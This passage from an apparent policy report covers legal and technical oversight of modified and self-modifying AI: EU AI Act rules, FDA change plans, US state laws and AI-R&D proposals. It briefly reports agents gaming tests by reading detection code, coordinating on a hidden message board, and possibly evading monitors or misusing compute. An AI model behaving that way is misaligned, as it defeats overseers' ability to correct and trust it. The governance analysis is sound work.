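| Limits on edits | They protect the original repository, but anyone with a copy can edit anything in it |
| Protected tests | Anyone with the tests can run them on a derivative, but its maker may not bother |
| Independent review | The original project can still refuse changes; forks need nobody's approval |
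| Signed provenance | It still identifies an unaltered copy, but a derivative may carry no signature or a false account of its origin |
| Gradual release | It is possible before publication, but not for weights that anyone can download |
| Rollback | Each user has to choose an earlier version |
| Recall | The developer can remove the download page and issue a warning, but can't delete copies |

Releasing a model's weights weakens provenance checks the least, because checking a signature doesn't require the publisher to control the copy. It weakens rollback and recall the most, so testing before publication matters more for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on a company's servers.

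A developer can still publish weights in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it looked for misuse. OpenAI could not undo any release, but problems with a small model could have been a reason to withhold the next. Websites that host models can also test popular derivatives and mark those without a traceable origin.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

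The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on who is legally responsible for a modified system. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. The provider of such a system is usually the company that sells it under its own name. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

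CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains when a later change is a "substantial modification". The change must not have been foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and it must either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a person or company other than the provider made the change, they become the provider.

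In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off, using a setting the vendor provides, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Much depends on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to describe possible future changes broadly.

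A change to the scaffold can count even if the weights stay the same. CERRE lists new tools, agent scaffolding and revised prompts among the changes that might affect a system's compliance. The agent's password log could therefore matter legally if the agent were part of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, Recital 128 in the Act's preamble says that automatic changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. This exception would not cover an agent that invents a tool nobody foresaw, if the tool affected compliance.

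The rules fit agents less well when nobody chose the risky use. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant that, while clearing a backlog, writes itself a tool to score job applicants. CERRE warns that the Act is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the law depends on someone having deliberately changed that purpose. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on a legal news site, linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together would be assessed as one system under the European Commission's draft guidelines. That would help classify the system but wouldn't settle who its provider is.

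An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. Apple, Microsoft and other CERRE members have an interest in how strict those guidelines are, and they gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. The paper's author takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

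### The one-third guideline for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

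For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The guidelines include a common approximation for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights:

| Change | Training operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edit | 0 | 0% |
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
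| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ | 18% |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% |

Only the last change crosses the line. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may do so now and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, which usually means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵. For other models, it is a third of 10²³. Someone who modifies a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would thus face a threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ if they knew that number, but a much stricter one of 3.3 × 10²² if the supplier kept it secret and they couldn't estimate it.

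A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification (but not the whole original model), have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models without systemic risk. If the original model did have systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. A small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals, as the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest, while a large amount of further training might only teach it a new language. The European Commission could in principle decide that a small modification changed a model's systemic risk enough to make the modifier a provider, because the guidelines call for a judgement in each case. The Commission's *General FAQ* sounds firmer and says that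 modifiers become providers only when they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The threshold also works poorly when several people modify a model in turn. If four people each use a tenth of the original compute, their changes add up to 40%, but none of them has crossed the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. By implication, the original provider must, though it may not know about these modifications.

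The Commission's count excludes experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to a better training method. It is unclear whether this exclusion still applies when an AI agent runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself. The answer could greatly change the total for a company whose agents do much of the research.

The guidelines can also cover models that a company never releases. A general-purpose model counts as being on the EU market if the company uses it internally in a process essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot might qualify. But the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research and development before release, so a company could argue that its research model is exempt.

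The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If a modified system injures someone, whoever substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so an injured person may have no claim under it against a volunteer who published a faulty modified version.

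### Approving a range of changes in advance

Another approach is to authorise software changes in advance. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without asking again.

Under the FDA's guidance, a maker's plan should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in lung scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects at least 95% of the tumours in a protected test set. The maker would have to withhold any version that detected fewer. It would need a new submission if it wanted the software to detect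 heart disease as well.

The EU's exception for planned changes is similar to the FDA's, but for most of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An FDA plan gets an outside review before the first change. This is slower, but it makes it harder for a company to define the permitted changes so broadly that they cover almost anything.

A company could write such a plan for a self-modifying agent. The plan might allow the agent to change its tools but not its permissions, and require each new version to pass a fixed set of protected tests. Passing those tests would then be a legal condition. This approach would work best for an agent with a narrow job, because nobody can list in advance the useful changes that a general research agent might invent.

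Even a change within the plan can cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second was designed around the old scores, so it may now alert staff too late for some patients. Each system needs its own plan, and someone also has to test them together.

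### State laws on large developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All companies covered by the law must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

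California requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Unlike the EU, it has no numerical test for such modifications. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts, so two companies could apply different standards.

SB 53 hardly applies to outsiders who modify a developer's model. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The fine-tune on 100 million tokens in the earlier example would fall short by a factor of more than a million. Someone who removes the safety training from a downloaded model may break other laws, but SB 53 does not require them to report the change.

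New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws require frameworks that cover internally used models, but neither requires information specifically about automated research, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress in Washington. They also conclude that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, for example, developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the state gets little warning from near misses.

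Three proposed federal laws would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require incident reports within 72 hours, including for internal use, and confidential summaries of internal risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangerous activity. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". That condition could exclude much of what companies do now, since their agents mostly work on tasks that people assign.

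### Proposals for AI-led development

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this idea into specific precautions in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 participants. They recommended that once agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should still thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power. If agents could also rapidly improve AI systems to the point where they could cause a catastrophe, the company should promptly tell its government about new dangers and protect its software from theft, including by the agents themselves.

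They define agents as doing most of a company's work when losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If agents multiply output by m and output is proportional to staff, losing the agents reduces output by a fraction 1 − 1/m and losing half the staff reduces it by half, so the threshold is m = 2. At the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported, losing the agents would reduce output by 75%, well past the threshold. At the outside estimate of 1.6 for engineering, it would reduce output by about 38%, which is below the threshold. The definition is therefore hard to apply while people disagree so much about how much agents raise productivity.

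Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as tools for communication and "not triggers for action". The more demanding threshold covers agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with only a few people helping and less than 100 times the training compute of leading developers. A company could hardly test for this safely by waiting to see whether it happens. The researchers recommend preparing early because most of the precautions would take more than two years to put in place.

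An article in the National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, in which firms name the people responsible for supervising their trading software. An AI company would name a senior person with the authority to pause an autonomous system, and would document human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named person has a clear reason to understand the system. But someone who has to approve thousands of small edits will soon approve them without reading, so it seems more practical to approve a limited range of changes in advance.

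The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how a voluntary code asks developers of the most advanced models to divide responsibility for systemic risk within their companies into four jobs: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and independent assurance. The code also asks developers to give the people doing these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. These measures might have helped at OpenAI, where staff found the agents' message board in June but didn't stop the test.

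Several research groups want more information about automated research. CSET, which held the workshop that Toner and colleagues described, found that early transparency laws don't focus on signs of automation. Fist and colleagues list useful facts to disclose, such as how often people intervene in agents' work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designs, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They would keep these disclosures voluntary and require companies to publish only information about managing risk, including the documents that set out how models should behave. Companies wouldn't have to reveal their research methods, but those with the most worrying figures would have the least reason to publish them.

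It is also unclear which figures should prompt action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says there are no agreed signals for closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The $875,000 project it announced in August 2026 aims to identify risk thresholds with developers and work out who should respond when a system crosses one. The grant is about 1% of the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues recommend as a minimum for the US government's AI testing centre.

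A useful signal must be hard to game and appear early enough for people to respond. The share of AI-written code is a poor guide to the speed of research, and evidence of faster progress without more staff or chips might come too late. Fist and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to respond. For example, if research automation passed a dangerous threshold, companies would get incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

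### Cost, secrecy and small developers

The strongest precautions are expensive. Clymer and colleagues think it would take years to protect a company's software from the most capable attackers, and a company that pays for this while its rivals don't may fall behind. Mandatory rules reduce that disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Cheaper measures, such as write limits, signatures and staged releases, are much easier to justify because they also prevent ordinary software faults.

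Companies can reasonably object that some disclosures would help competitors or attackers. A detailed account of a monitoring system could show people how to avoid it. It might also help AI agents avoid it, since DGM agents gamed their test more often when they could see the detection code. Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies already know most of the general technical facts about one another's progress, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial concerns. They accept that breakthroughs may need to stay secret. Confidential reports to a government body would partly solve this problem, but outside researchers couldn't check the government's conclusions.

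Small developers have a different complaint. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend can't afford a legal assessment, and a volunteer project might close if it had to examine every derivative. The EU's one-third guideline and the American revenue and compute thresholds mostly spare such people, but they also leave thousands of modifications, including a few that may be dangerous, with no one clearly responsible in law. Automatic records would reduce this gap. If fine-tuning software also wrote and signed a record of the parent model, the data and the settings, an honest modifier would have almost nothing extra to do. A dishonest one could still leave the record out, but users and hosting sites could then treat its absence as a warning.
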